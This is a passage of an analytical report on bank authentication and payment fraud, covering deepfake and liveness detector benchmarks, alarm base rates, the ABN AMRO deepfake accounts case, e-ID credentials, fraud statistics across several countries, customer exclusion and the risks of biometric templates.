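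ISO/IEC 30107-3 also covers only what somebody presents to the camera or other sensor, so a product can do well under the standard and have no protection against injected video. A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, has filled part of this gap since 2024 by having testers examine both the fake material and how it gets into the software. Neither document sets a universal pass mark, so the laboratory, a certification scheme or the buyer has to decide how many errors are too many. A bank that asks a vendor only for a certificate may therefore learn less than it expects.

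### How well detectors cope with fakes they have not seen

Detectors learn from examples, so a bank needs to know how well they catch fakes from generators that were missing from the training data, whether because the vendor left them out or because they did not exist yet.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested detectors on deepfakes that people had come across online in 2024. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The study used AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine item, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For leading open-source detectors, AUC was 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than on older test collections, which left many of them close to guesswork.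 Commercial products did better, and the best reached an accuracy of roughly 78 per cent on video, 82 per cent on images and 89 per cent on audio, still below what the researchers expected from a human forensic analyst.

In a 2025 study by Australia's national science agency and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, Binh Le and colleagues tested 16 leading detectors and found that none could reliably identify real-world deepfakes.

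For cloned speech, the most useful test is ASVspoof 5, a competition whose results Xin Wang and colleagues published in 2026. The organisers collected recordings from about 2,000 speakers and fakes made by 32 algorithms, and the final test used algorithms that were not in the training data. Fifty-three teams took part. They were compared by equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes as often as it rejects real speech. The best system trained only on the organisers' data had a rate above 8 per cent. When teams could use outside data and large pre-trained speech models, the best rate was about 2.6 per cent. Systems did worse on clips designed to evade detectors, and banks should expect to encounter some of these.

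People cannot reliably detect cloned voices by ear. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, 2025) found that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a clone as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time.

Public results for liveness software are older and less extensive, because laboratories usually test a product for its vendor, who decides what to publish. In 2023 NIST compared 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on nine types of presentation attack. Some developers' software caught two or three types well, but none caught all nine. Both the products and the fakes have probably improved since then.

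None of these tests reproduces a bank's conditions. The videos in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* came from social media, often after several rounds of compression, whereas a bank controls the app that takes the picture, can ask for another attempt, and knows something about the phone. I expect a good commercial product to do noticeably better in a bank's app than these figures. But a criminal whom the software rejects can try again with a better tool, which tests on a fixed research collection don't capture.

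### What 96 per cent accuracy would mean

A more recent figure comes from a Hong Kong bank. The HKMA runs a "sandbox" in which banks test generative AI under its guidance, and the second round included tests of deepfake detection. Ping An Digital Bank used software from a sister company, OneConnect, to check applicants' selfies. The bank's chief executive put the detection accuracy at over 96 per cent in a company release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA's Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort* (2026). The release does not give the number of selfies, the share that were fake, or the number of genuine customers the software flagged. HSBC also tested deepfake detection in the sandbox, but the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *滙豐香港成功試驗兩項針對客戶體驗及防騙能力用例* gives no accuracy figure.

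Accuracy alone is hard to interpret. If 96 per cent of the test selfies were genuine, software that accepted every selfie would also be 96 per cent accurate. To see what the figure could mean in daily use, suppose that the software catches 96 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 4 per cent of genuine customers, and that 100 sessions in every million are fake.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
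| Fake sessions | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Genuine sessions | 39,996 | 959,904 | 999,900 |
| Total | 40,092 | 959,908 | 1,000,000 |

Of about 40,000 alarms, 96 are real, or roughly one in 418. The software has made no more mistakes than its specification allows. Genuine customers are simply so numerous that 4 per cent of them swamp the fakes. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are fake, *s* the share of fakes caught and *f* the share of genuine customers flagged, then the share of alarms that are real is

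*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 0.0096 per cent, less than 1/400 of 4 per cent.

The assumed rate of 100 in a million is plausible. In a company article on the Chinese news site Qianlong, *金融壹账通携手平安数字银行完成香港金管局GenA.I.沙盒测试* (2026), OneConnect reports over 90 million uses of its software in mainland China and more than 20,000 blocked attacks. That is about 220 attacks per million uses, not counting attacks the software missed. At that rate, about one alarm in 190 would be real. The article puts the detection rate above 99 per cent but again gives no false-alarm rate.

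A bank can still benefit from such a tool. If an employee spent five minutes on each of the 40,092 alarms, the work would take about 3,340 hours, or a year's work for two people, which a bank with a million applicants could afford. But the employee might not be able to tell a good fake from a real face either, so it would make more sense to send flagged applicants to a different kind of check, such as a chip scan or a branch visit. This would inconvenience about 4 per cent of honest customers, and the bank would refuse nobody because of an alarm alone.

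A larger share of alarms is correct when a gang concentrates on one bank. If 50 of 1,000 applications are fake, the same software raises 86 alarms, of which 48 are correct. Banks that watch for sudden rises in alarms, or for many applications from the same phone, can therefore learn more from a mediocre detector than its average performance suggests.

### The 47 accounts at ABN AMRO

A Dutch court has convicted a man of the fraud that ValidSoft used as evidence of a gap in the AI Act. In March 2026 prosecutors alleged fraud involving 46 accounts at ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks (Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, 2026). On 17 June the Amsterdam court sentenced the 34-year-old to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, for opening 47 accounts in 2025 (Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen*, 2026).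 He must also pay the bank just over €13,000 (Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, 2026).

The fraud went on for months, and criminals used the accounts for bank impersonation scams, among other things (Drimble, *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers*, 2026). The damages owed to ABN AMRO probably exclude most of what the victims of those scams lost.

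Police arrested a second suspect, a 38-year-old from Almere, on 28 October. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* does not name the bank, but a co-suspect was sentenced to two and a half years in June, so this is almost certainly the same case. The bank went to the police in May 2025, after an internal investigation found an account opened with a false identity document. A year earlier, the finance minister assured the Dutch parliament that a reported theft involving face recognition had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2024).

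The case is weaker evidence about synthetic identities because the names belonged to real people. Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others came from people who answered a fake advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their passport or identity card.

The applicant supplied both pictures that ABN AMRO compared, the document and the selfie. When the bank introduced sign-up by selfie, it also required a one-cent payment from an existing account, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. It is unclear whether the bank still required this in 2025.

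Better liveness detection might have stopped some of the 47 applications, depending on what the fraudster showed the camera. Reading the chip in the identity document would very probably have stopped all of them, because the fraudster had copies, which have no chip.

### Identity credentials signed by the state

Modern passports and many identity cards contain a chip with the holder's details and photograph, which the issuing state has signed digitally. A bank can check them in four steps:

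1. When the state issues the document, it calculates a short code from the data on the chip and signs that code with a secret key that only the state holds.
2. The applicant holds the document against a phone, and the bank's app reads the data and the signature.
3. The bank recalculates the code and checks the signature with the state's public key, which anyone may have. If anybody has changed a letter of the name or a pixel of the photograph, the signature no longer fits.
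4. The bank compares the applicant's live face with the photograph from the chip.

Checking the signed data on a passport's chip removes most of the guesswork about the document. An invented person has no signed record, and a better AI image generator does not help to forge a signature, so this check does not need a detector that keeps up with new software. The fourth step still depends on face matching and liveness detection, because someone could be holding another person's passport. FINMA has allowed Swiss institutions to use chip data since 2021.

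An e-ID can replace the fourth step as well. The state issues a signed credential to the holder's phone, and the phone proves that it holds the matching secret key, so the bank does not need to judge a face. In a December 2025 consultation, FINMA proposed letting institutions offer the e-ID as an option for opening accounts (FINMA, 2025), and the October circular adopted the idea. In *e‑ID* (2026), the Swiss Bankers Association called for full recognition of the credential across all identification procedures.

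EU law is moving the same way. Member states have until the end of 2026 to offer citizens a digital identity wallet, and banks will have to accept it about a year later. The new EU anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, lists secure electronic identification as one way to verify a customer. In a 2025 consultation draft, the EBA proposed making it the normal route for remote customers, with document and selfie checks as the fallback.

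Critics can fairly reply that the state has to check faces too. Under the Swiss design, people can apply for the e-ID in an app, and the federal police compare a recording of the applicant's face with the photograph in the state's register. A fake that passed this check would give a criminal a genuine credential that every bank accepts, whereas one that passed ABN AMRO's check would open accounts only at that bank. Relying on a single state credential has other risks. In November 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards after researchers found a flaw in the chips that no bank could have repaired.

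I think the state is still better placed than a bank, for reasons that have little to do with its software. It compares the face with a photograph that the applicant did not supply. It checks each person once every few years instead of at every bank, so it can use a slower procedure, with in-person appointments for doubtful cases. It can also revoke a credential everywhere at once. A bank has none of these advantages, but it needs its own face check for foreigners and others without a suitable document, and that fallback will attract the criminals whom the signed credential keeps out. A supervisor that accepts the e-ID should therefore hold the fallback to a measured standard, and the Swiss liveness duty is only a first step towards one.

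Neither approach addresses the last row of the first table. Many fraudulent accounts pass every check at opening and come to light only when somebody else takes control of them or money disappears, according to *What FINMA's First Digital Fraud Guidance Means for Swiss Banks* by Vyntra, which sells fraud-detection software. Vyntra adds that some people are tricked into opening an account and handing over access. Their faces are real and the state's signature is valid, so only the way money moves through the account afterwards can reveal the fraud. Transaction monitoring is therefore part of the defence against false customers as well as false payments.

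## Whether fraud fell after authentication was tightened

Banks count fraudulent payments, and several central banks publish the totals. These figures should show whether fraud fell after supervisors tightened authentication, but the answer depends on what is counted. A total in euros can rise because people make more payments, so the fraud rate (fraudulent payments as a share of all payments) is usually a better guide. A count that leaves out payments the customer approved can fall while criminals steal just as much by persuading people to pay.

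### Card payments in Europe

The fullest figures are in the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, which the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank compile from half-yearly returns by banks and payment firms. Firms in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) reported €4.2 billion of fraud in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. Payments grew too, so the fraud rate stayed at about 0.002 per cent, or €2 in every €100,000.

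In 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area that did not use strong customer authentication had twice the fraud rate, by value, of those that did. The rate was 17 times higher than for domestic card payments when the merchant's payment firm was outside the area, where strong authentication is often not required.

Authentication cannot explain all of the 17-fold gap, because even authenticated card payments had much higher fraud rates when the merchant's firm was outside the area. The comparison inside the area is also imperfect. The payments that skip the check range from contactless payments in shops, which criminals seldom exploit, to online charges that a merchant starts under an earlier agreement, which have some of the highest fraud rates.

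In 2024, remote card payments exempted because a bank had analysed them and judged them low-risk had a fraud rate of 0.08 to 0.09 per cent. The rate for all remote card payments was 0.091 per cent, so the exempted ones were about as risky as the rest, which is unimpressive for payments that banks had picked out as safe. The EBA and ECB compare rates like this with the 0.033 per cent average for all card payments. That makes the exemptions look dangerous, but the average includes payments in shops.

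These figures cannot show what happened when the rule began to apply in 2019, because their full coverage starts in 2022. *Payment card fraud* (Ardizzi, Bonifacio and Painelli, 2020) found that the online fraud rate in Italy and Europe had already been falling since 2016. Authentication may have contributed to that decline, because the EBA had asked banks in some countries, in earlier guidelines, to use it from August 2015.

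### The Italian comparison

The most careful attempt to isolate the rule's effect is *The security of retail payment instruments* (Cologgi, 2023), by a Bank of Italy economist. It used half-yearly returns from more than 500 Italian banks and payment firms from late 2019 to the end of 2021. Over that period, the share of remote payments with strong authentication rose from about a tenth to almost half. The fraud rate fell by 52 per cent for remote card payments and by 30 per cent for e-money (money stored electronically, for example on a prepaid card).

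The pandemic changed how people shopped in the same years, and some firms have better technology or more cautious customers than others. Cologgi therefore compared each firm with itself over time and removed changes that were common to all firms in the same half-year. The model was

log(fraud) = *a* + *x* · log(payments) + firm effect + period effect,

estimated separately for payments with and without strong authentication. Here *x* is roughly the percentage by which a firm's total fraud rises when payments of one type rise by 1 per cent. For domestic card payments, *x* was 0.13 with strong authentication and 0.31 without it. Cologgi concluded that strong authentication cuts the risk of fraud by 58 per cent for cards and, by the same method, 81 per cent for e-money.

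These estimates are probably too high. Suppose a bank handles €30 million of remote card payments with strong authentication and €70 million without it, and that €1 in every €1,000 is fraudulent in both groups. Total fraud is €100,000. If the authenticated payments grow by 10 per cent, fraud rises by €3,000, or 3 per cent. The same growth in unauthenticated payments raises fraud by 7 per cent. The values of *x* are then 0.3 and 0.7, so authentication seems to cut the risk by 57 per cent even though the fraud rate is the same in both groups. Authenticated payments were the smaller group in Italy for most of the period, so their smaller share probably explains some of the measured gap.

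The same problem affects the paper's finding that exempted payments carry no extra risk. Exempted payments made up only 3 per cent of unauthenticated remote card payments at the start and 24 per cent at the end, so a low *x* was to be expected.

Strong authentication very likely reduced card fraud, since the raw rates, the Italian trend and the comparison within Europe all suggest a drop. The size of the reduction is uncertain. Cologgi's rougher estimate, which assumes the fraud rate would otherwise have stayed at its 2019 level, is a saving of about €25 million a year in Italy.

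### Transfers by deceived customers

Among credit transfers, by contrast, authenticated payments had a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones. The EBA and ECB explain that banks mostly skip authentication for transfers of little interest to criminals, such as those between a customer's own accounts. The rate for authenticated transfers is also higher because deceived customers authenticate correctly, so the fraud is counted as an authenticated payment.

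The European returns separate orders issued by the fraudster (broadly, account takeover) from "manipulation of the payer" (broadly, authorised payment fraud). Manipulation's share of credit transfer fraud rose from 65 per cent in 2023 to 74 per cent in 2024. The same change happened faster in Ireland a year later, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment Fraud Statistics 2025*.

| Credit transfer fraud | Payer deceived | All other types |
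|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area, 2023 | €1.31 billion | €0.71 billion |
| European Economic Area, 2024 | €1.85 billion | €0.65 billion |
| Change | +41% | −8% |
| Ireland, 2024 | €31 million | €37 million |
| Ireland, 2025 | €56 million | €27 million |
| Change | +82% | −26% |

In both cases, fraud by deception rose by more than total fraud did, and everything else fell. This would fit criminals who could no longer break into accounts turning to deceiving the owners instead. But the totals would look the same if better authentication had reduced account takeover while deception grew for other reasons, such as fraudulent advertising or better voice clones. No public statistics track whether the same criminals switched methods.

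Part of the change may also come from how banks classify fraud, since a case in which the customer read out a code could plausibly be reported as either type. Ireland's jump of more than 20 percentage points in one year is large enough to raise that suspicion. The EBA and ECB warn about misclassified returns and advise against comparing figures from different editions of their report.

Counting cases instead of money hides the shift to deception. In the second half of 2025, Italian firms reported 457,000 fraudulent card payments and only 31,900 fraudulent transfers, according to Bank of Italy data in Il Sole 24 Ore. But the transfers were worth €88.7 million, about €2,800 each, while the card payments were worth €36.5 million, about €80 each. *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that over the same six months the number of cases in Cyprus fell by 5 per cent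 from a year earlier, while their value rose by 16 per cent.

Changes in total fraud are hard to interpret because payments also grew. Between early 2022 and late 2024, the number of instant transfers in the EU countries with full data rose by 98 per cent, while the number of fraudulent ones rose by 175 per cent. The value of instant transfers rose by 74 per cent and the value of fraud by 59 per cent. The fraud rate therefore rose when measured by number of transfers but fell when measured by value.

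Surveys avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on what banks report. The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026) includes survey results in which more than 10 per cent of people in Ireland said they had been victims of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9 per cent in 2019. The figures cover fraud in general, so they cannot be used to test an authentication rule, but they are not evidence that the rule made people in Ireland safer overall.

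### Who bore the losses

European customers bore about 85 per cent of the €2.2 billion lost to credit-transfer fraud in 2024, but only 38 per cent of card fraud losses. Austria was the main exception, with payment firms bearing about 40 per cent of transfer losses. The EBA and ECB suspect that many firms treat every authenticated payment as authorised and so refuse refunds. Under the 2015 directive, a record of authentication does not necessarily prove that the customer consented.

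Italian complaints fit this suspicion. A Bank of Italy report on complaints, described by Il Sole 24 Ore, found that firms accepted 28 per cent of victims' claims and refused some of the others on the ground that the payment had met the required security standards. In Ireland, total losses rose by 46 per cent to €112.7 million in 2025, and customers bore 77 per cent of losses on credit transfers and 97 per cent on e-money.

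Stricter authentication can change who pays for a fraud even when it does not prevent the fraud. A bank's losses may fall because criminals steal less, or because an authenticated payment gives the bank a better reason to refuse a refund. A supervisor who looked only at banks' losses would count both as improvement.

### The 59 per cent fall in Vietnam

Fraud in Vietnam reportedly fell by about 60 per cent after face checks became compulsory for larger transfers. Biometric Update took the figure from Trusting Social, a company that sells identity checks to Vietnamese banks, but it originally came from the State Bank of Vietnam. The state news agency, VNA, reported that fraud and theft cases involving individuals had fallen by 59 per cent compared with the period before July 2024, and accounts receiving illicit funds by 52 per cent.

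The State Bank published earlier figures in September 2024, nearly three months after the rule began. In August 2024, cases were 50 per cent below the monthly average for January to July, and accounts receiving fraudulent money were 72 per cent below it, according to Việt Nam News' *Banking scam cases dropped sharply after biometric authentication application*. The comparison may slightly understate the fall, since the average includes July, when the rule already applied. A drop in payments does not explain the fall, because the number of daily transactions hardly changed, as VDSC (2024), a securities firm, notes. The later figure for receiving accounts is smaller than 72 per cent, which may mean that criminals had found new accounts, or only that the State Bank compared different periods.

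The absolute numbers are very small, at about 700 fraud cases and 682 accounts according to VietNamNet. Irish firms reported roughly 2,900 fraudulent credit transfers a month in 2025, in a country with about a twentieth of Vietnam's population. Fraud is unlikely to be so much rarer in Vietnam. The State Bank's figures come from banks' reports, which probably include only cases the banks recognised as fraud. If a criminal coached a customer through a face check by phone, the bank might well treat the payment as genuine and not report it.

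Other changes happened at the same time. Trusting Social says that when banks had to match every account to a real person, they could not match 86 million of 200 million accounts, and had closed those by late 2025. Closing that many accounts would hinder money mules even without face checks on transfers. The central bank and the Ministry of Public Security were also running a joint campaign against payment fraud, which VCCI News' *Banks and Police Collaborate to Combat E-Payment Fraud* (2024) credits with part of the improvement.

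Within a month of the start, Việt Nam News' *An upheaval called biometric authentication* reported concern about new forms of fraud. The State Bank's percentages do not separate account takeover from payments that customers approved, so they cannot show whether fraudsters switched from taking over accounts to deceiving customers. They are decent evidence that the measures as a whole, including the closures, reduced the kind of fraud that Vietnamese banks record.

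### Singapore, India, Thailand and the Philippines

Losses to all scams recorded by Singapore's police rose from S$652 million in 2023 to S$1.1 billion in 2024, the year the major banks stopped accepting one-time passwords at login from customers with a digital token. One victim's loss of about S$125 million in cryptocurrency accounts for a good part of the increase. In more than four-fifths of the reports, victims made the transfers themselves, so a safer login would not have helped them. Losses to phishing, the fraud the change was meant to stop, also rose, from S$14.2 million to more than S$50 million. That category includes fraud using stolen card details, which the login change does not prevent, and the change applied for only part of the year. In the first half of 2025, total scam losses were about an eighth lower than a year before.

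In India, two official series moved in opposite directions before the 2025 Directions on authentication existed. The Reserve Bank's total for card and internet fraud, which covers cases of at least ₹100,000 (a little over US$1,000), fell from ₹14.6 billion in the year to March 2024 to ₹5.2 billion in the following year. Losses reported to the government's cybercrime portal rose from about ₹75 billion in 2023 to ₹228 billion in 2024. Banks report the first figure and victims the second, which includes investment scams and other payments that the victim approved. Supporters and critics of the Directions will each be able to cite a series that suits them, whatever the Directions achieve. The Directions took effect on 1 April 2026, so the first full-year figures that could reflect them will be for the year to March 2027.

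The Thai police opened their online complaints system in March 2022, only about a year before the central bank announced compulsory face scans, so there is little earlier data for comparison. An emergency decree that made it easier for banks to share information and freeze suspicious payments also took effect in March 2023. Any fall in Thai fraud after the middle of that year could be due to either measure. The malware that collected Thai customers' face recordings is better evidence of the rule's effect than the fraud totals, because it shows criminals responding specifically to the face scans.

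Only baseline figures are available for the Philippines. The BSP logged 70,000 fraud complaints in 2024. A government cybercrime centre recorded 10,004 cases that year, three times as many as in 2023, with losses of almost US$11.4 million. The BSP's deadline for replacing one-time passwords passed in June 2026, and a comparison will need at least a year of figures after that.

### Whether fraud moved to weaker targets

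If one bank improves its checks, criminals may move to another. Trusting Social's founder says this happened in Vietnam, where institutions that did not build good systems "became the new target". The claim is plausible, but it comes from someone who sells such systems, and the State Bank has not published figures for individual banks.

Italian evidence points the other way, at least for cards. D'Amato, Finaldi Russo and colleagues (2025), in *The risk of payment card fraud*, found that customers of larger firms faced a higher risk between 2015 and 2024, probably because larger firms offer criminals more potential victims. A criminal who sends a million fake messages in the name of the biggest bank will reach many of its customers, however good its security is. But larger firms are not always more secure, so this finding does not quite test the claim about Vietnam.

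The stronger evidence comes from comparing payments by destination. Irish firms reported 55 per cent more fraud on payments to places outside the European Economic Area in 2025 than in 2024, but only 5 per cent more on domestic payments. The rise outside the area made up about three-fifths of the total increase, though much of it may have come from customers being deceived into sending money abroad. Card fraud shows the effect of weaker rules more directly, since 44 per cent of its value in Ireland involved payments outside the area.

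In Ireland the e-money fraud rate rose from 0.029 to 0.049 per cent in a year, which could mean criminals prefer newer payment firms to banks. Across the whole area, however, the e-money fraud rate fell between 2022 and 2024.

Fraud shifted in a similar way in the United States when banks switched to chip cards. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) reports that criminals who could no longer copy cards turned to online purchases, where the chip gives no protection. The authors also caution about such comparisons, because victims' losses fell even in categories of identity theft unrelated to cards. They suspect that changes to the national survey in 2016 explain part of the fall.

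Adams (2026) reports in *Adyen scanned $1.6 trillion for fraud. Here's what it found* that the Dutch payment processor Adyen sees payment crime declining overall while the threat shifts to AI and to misuse by consumers, which is hard to spot. Adyen sells fraud prevention, so it has an interest in saying that new threats are emerging.

### A comparison that could identify the effect

To measure a rule's effect, a researcher needs to compare payments or firms that differ only in whether the rule covers them. Several rules have made such comparisons possible, mostly by accident.

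One way to measure the effect of strong authentication is to compare countries that introduced it at different times. Britain finished introducing it in March 2022 (Ochiana, 2023, *PSD2 in the UK*), more than a year after the euro area's extra time for online card payments ended. Comparing online card fraud in 2021 could have shown what difference the rule made, but the joint European figures have full coverage only from 2022.

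A second comparison is possible where a rule has a threshold. Vietnam has required a face match for transfers above VND 10 million since July 2024, so a researcher could count fraudulent transfers just below and just above that amount before and after the rule took effect. Criminals can switch to smaller transfers, so a fall above the threshold would not be enough to show that the rule reduced fraud overall. If monthly fraud between VND 10 million and 12 million fell by 500 cases, and fraud between VND 8 million and 10 million rose by 300, the rule would have prevented at most 200 cases a month. The State Bank does not break down its published figures by amount.

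The Philippines may offer the best test. The BSP's strictest requirements apply only to firms above its ₱75 million threshold for online transactions, and firms just above and just below that line should be fairly similar apart from the rule. But if criminals move from the larger firms to the smaller ones, comparing the two groups exaggerates the benefit. Suppose each group had 100 cases a month before the deadline, and that afterwards the larger firms have 60 and the smaller firms 120. The comparison shows a benefit of 60 cases, but total fraud fell by only 20, from 200 to 180. A researcher would have to report both numbers. Half the gap between them, 20 cases here, is the fraud that moved to less protected firms.

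The BSP could obtain most of what this study needs from the transaction logs that Circular 1213 requires banks to keep. A researcher would also need each firm's average volume, the date and amount of each fraudulent payment, and whether the customer approved it. Firms just below the volume threshold may have adopted some of the measures voluntarily, and there may be too few firms near it for a precise answer.

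No regulator seems to publish fraud data for individual firms. The European figures come closest, with separate fraud rates for each exemption, but they are totals for whole countries or the entire area. Cologgi could compare firms only because the Bank of Italy holds their returns. Publishing anonymous figures for each firm would let outsiders repeat the analysis and correct its method. The EU has time to collect a proper baseline, because its Payment Services Regulation will not apply before autumn 2028.

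### Whether the figures record AI

The European returns on credit transfers do not record whether a criminal used AI. Firms classify each fraud as an order the fraudster issued, an order the fraudster altered or manipulation of the payer, so a cloned voice falls into the same category as a forged letter. The Irish figures use the same types. In late 2025 the EU's financial supervisory authorities published a factsheet on AI-enabled fraud, which Huertas and Schmidt summarise in *Reviewing EU Payments, Crypto-Assets and AI-linked fraud trends*. The factsheet describes five kinds of scam, from impersonation to fake online shops, but does not indicate how common any of them is.

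The Bank of Italy received 60 reports in 2025 of attempted scams that misused its name or logo, twice as many as before. Some used AI-generated pictures and videos of its governor, but the bank did not publish how many. American and British police counts identify cases involving AI, but they do not show how the victim's bank authenticated the payment. As a result, nobody can calculate how often AI-enabled fraud gets past strong authentication, or compare that rate with the rate for other fraud.

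There is some indirect evidence that criminals are not using AI to defeat authentication on a large scale. If they were, fraud on authenticated payments should be rising, but for Irish card payments it fell from 0.01 per cent of authenticated payments in 2022 to 0.005 per cent in 2025. Fraud that deceives the payer has increased, and a voice clone can help a criminal commit it without defeating any check.

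Recording AI use in fraud returns would be easier for some frauds than others. A bank usually cannot tell whether a customer heard a cloned voice on the phone, so it would be guessing if it reported one. But it knows when its own software catches a fake face or an injected video, and it often learns later which accounts were opened with such fakes. Supervisors could start by asking how many fakes were caught and how many accounts were opened with fakes that got through, which would also help them measure how well the checks work outside a laboratory.

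## Excluded customers, biometric databases and payments made by AI agents

Fraud returns record the criminals who got past a bank's checks but not the honest customers who failed them. The EU's Payment Services Regulation will not change this, because Article 82 of the text that the Council of the EU circulated in April makes banks report how many refunds they refused and why, but not how many genuine customers they turned away. Making banks refund losses gives them good reason to tighten their checks, so it could shut out more people than a supervisor's list of approved methods would.

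### Who fails the checks

Kaniz Fatima, Michael Schuckers and colleagues recruited 3,991 people to test five products that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document (*A Large-Scale Study of Performance and Equity of Commercial Remote Identity Verification Technologies Across Demographics*, 2024). One product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than other participants. Two products showed no significant difference by age, gender, race or skin tone, but one of those two still rejected about a tenth of all genuine users.

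A larger test by the US standards agency NIST, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), covered 189 face-matching algorithms. False rejection rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. With poorer photographs taken at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean were wrongly rejected more often, especially if they were older. False acceptance rates varied far more, often by a factor of ten and sometimes by more than a hundred. For many algorithms they were highest among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa. Some customers may therefore be more likely both to be locked out of their own accounts and to have an impostor get in.

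*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (2019), by Cynthia Cook, John Howard and colleagues, describes a test in which 363 volunteers used eleven commercial face-capture systems. People with darker skin had slower transactions and lower match scores, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the system that took the picture. Those systems were fixed installations, so the finding applies to cheap phones only by analogy. Circular 1213 excludes some phone owners more directly, because the BSP tells banks to keep their apps off devices with outdated software. Those excluded will often be people who cannot afford a newer phone.

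Error rates by disability are much harder to find, although the causes of error are clear. A customer with facial paralysis may be unable to blink or smile on request, and a blind customer may not know whether their face is in the frame. Bank of Cyprus' *European Accessibility Act* cites a 2022 European Central Bank survey of national central banks, which identified strong customer authentication as a barrier to electronic payment for many people with disabilities. The ECB acknowledges in its *Recommendations for fostering accessibility to electronic retail payments* that the survey behind them had limited representativeness. This evidence shows that the problem exists, but not how many customers it affects.

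### Fallbacks and the fraud they let back in

Since 28 June 2025 the European Accessibility Act has required banks to make consumer services accessible to people with disabilities, of whom there are more than 80 million in the EU, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Article 88 of the Payment Services Regulation goes further on authentication. It requires banks to give every customer, including older people and those with low digital skills, at least one free method suited to their situation. Banks must also help customers who ask, offer more than one method, and not make authentication depend on owning a smartphone, unless the customer has agreed to an app-only service.

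Article 88 also exempts the bank from having to provide a device, which could undo much of this. A customer without a smartphone who must authenticate for free, on equipment they already own, will probably get a code by text or landline call, methods that supervisors elsewhere are trying to retire. A small code generator with large buttons or a speaker would be safer, and a bank may supply one, but cost remains a reason not to.

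Criminals can also use a weak fallback. Suppose a face check accepts one fake in 1,000 and telephone staff accept one impostor in 50. A criminal who can choose the telephone line succeeds 2 per cent of the time, and improving the face check does not lower that rate.

The damage a weak fallback does depends on who may use it. Suppose 30,000 of a bank's million customers cannot pass the face check. If the bank offers the telephone line to anyone who fails, all million accounts are only as safe as the telephone line. If the bank registers the 30,000 in advance and refuses the line to everybody else, a criminal can exploit it only against those 30,000 accounts. Singapore's banks did something similar when they stopped accepting one-time passwords from customers with a digital token but kept accepting them from others. Switching an account to the weaker method then becomes a sensitive change,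 and a cooling-off period suits it well.

That protects most customers by leaving the risk with the people who had the least choice about it. A bank can compensate by setting lower default limits on those accounts or monitoring them more closely, although lower limits are also a form of exclusion. Branch visits are safer than telephone calls but hardest for people who cannot travel. The legal article *Strong Customer Authentication under PSD3 and PSR and Financial Inclusion* (2025) questions whether security and ease of use have to be traded against each other, given how fast the technology has moved. Most customers probably don't face that trade-off, but a customer who has no phone, lives far from a branch and cannot use a keypad still faces it in full.

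### What a bank risks by storing faces

Central stores of face templates, like those in the Philippine draft on server-side biometrics, would attract criminals. How much a thief could gain from them depends on what a template reveals.

A face template is a list of numbers that software calculates from a picture. In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2018), Guangcan Mai and colleagues trained software to turn templates back into pictures. When face-matching software was set to wrongly accept one stranger in 1,000, it accepted about 95 per cent of the rebuilt faces as matches for the original photograph and 58 per cent as matches for a different photograph of the same person. The second test is closer to what a thief would need to do, and 58 per cent is high enough to be a concern, because banks sometimes treat templates as harmless on the grounds that nobody can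 recognise a person by reading the numbers.

Customers can change a leaked password but not a leaked face. Cancellable biometrics, which Singapore's supervisor has suggested, partly solve this problem. The bank stores *g*(*face*, *s*), where *g* is a scrambling function and *s* a secret value. After a theft it picks a new *s*, and the stolen records no longer match anything. But this restores safety only if nobody can reconstruct the face from the stolen record. A thief who recovers the picture can show it to the camera at any bank, whatever *s* the bank uses, and liveness detection is then the only remaining defence.

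In August 2019, security researchers working with the website vpnMentor found an open database belonging to BioStar 2, an access-control system made by the South Korean company Suprema. The Guardian reported that it held the fingerprints of more than a million people, along with face-recognition data and unencrypted passwords, and that banks were among the system's users. Suprema later said that the incident affected far fewer people than the reports suggested. Staff used the fingerprints to open doors, so the exposure did not give anyone access to customers' accounts.

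India's Aadhaar-enabled payment system lets people withdraw cash from local agents with an identity number and a fingerprint, which suits customers who have no card or smartphone. Criminals copied fingerprints from land-registry documents that state governments had put online, cast them in silicone and emptied accounts. The identity authority responded in February 2023 with a stronger test of whether a finger is live. The fraud harmed the previously excluded people whom the system had brought into banking, and they had no second factor to protect them.

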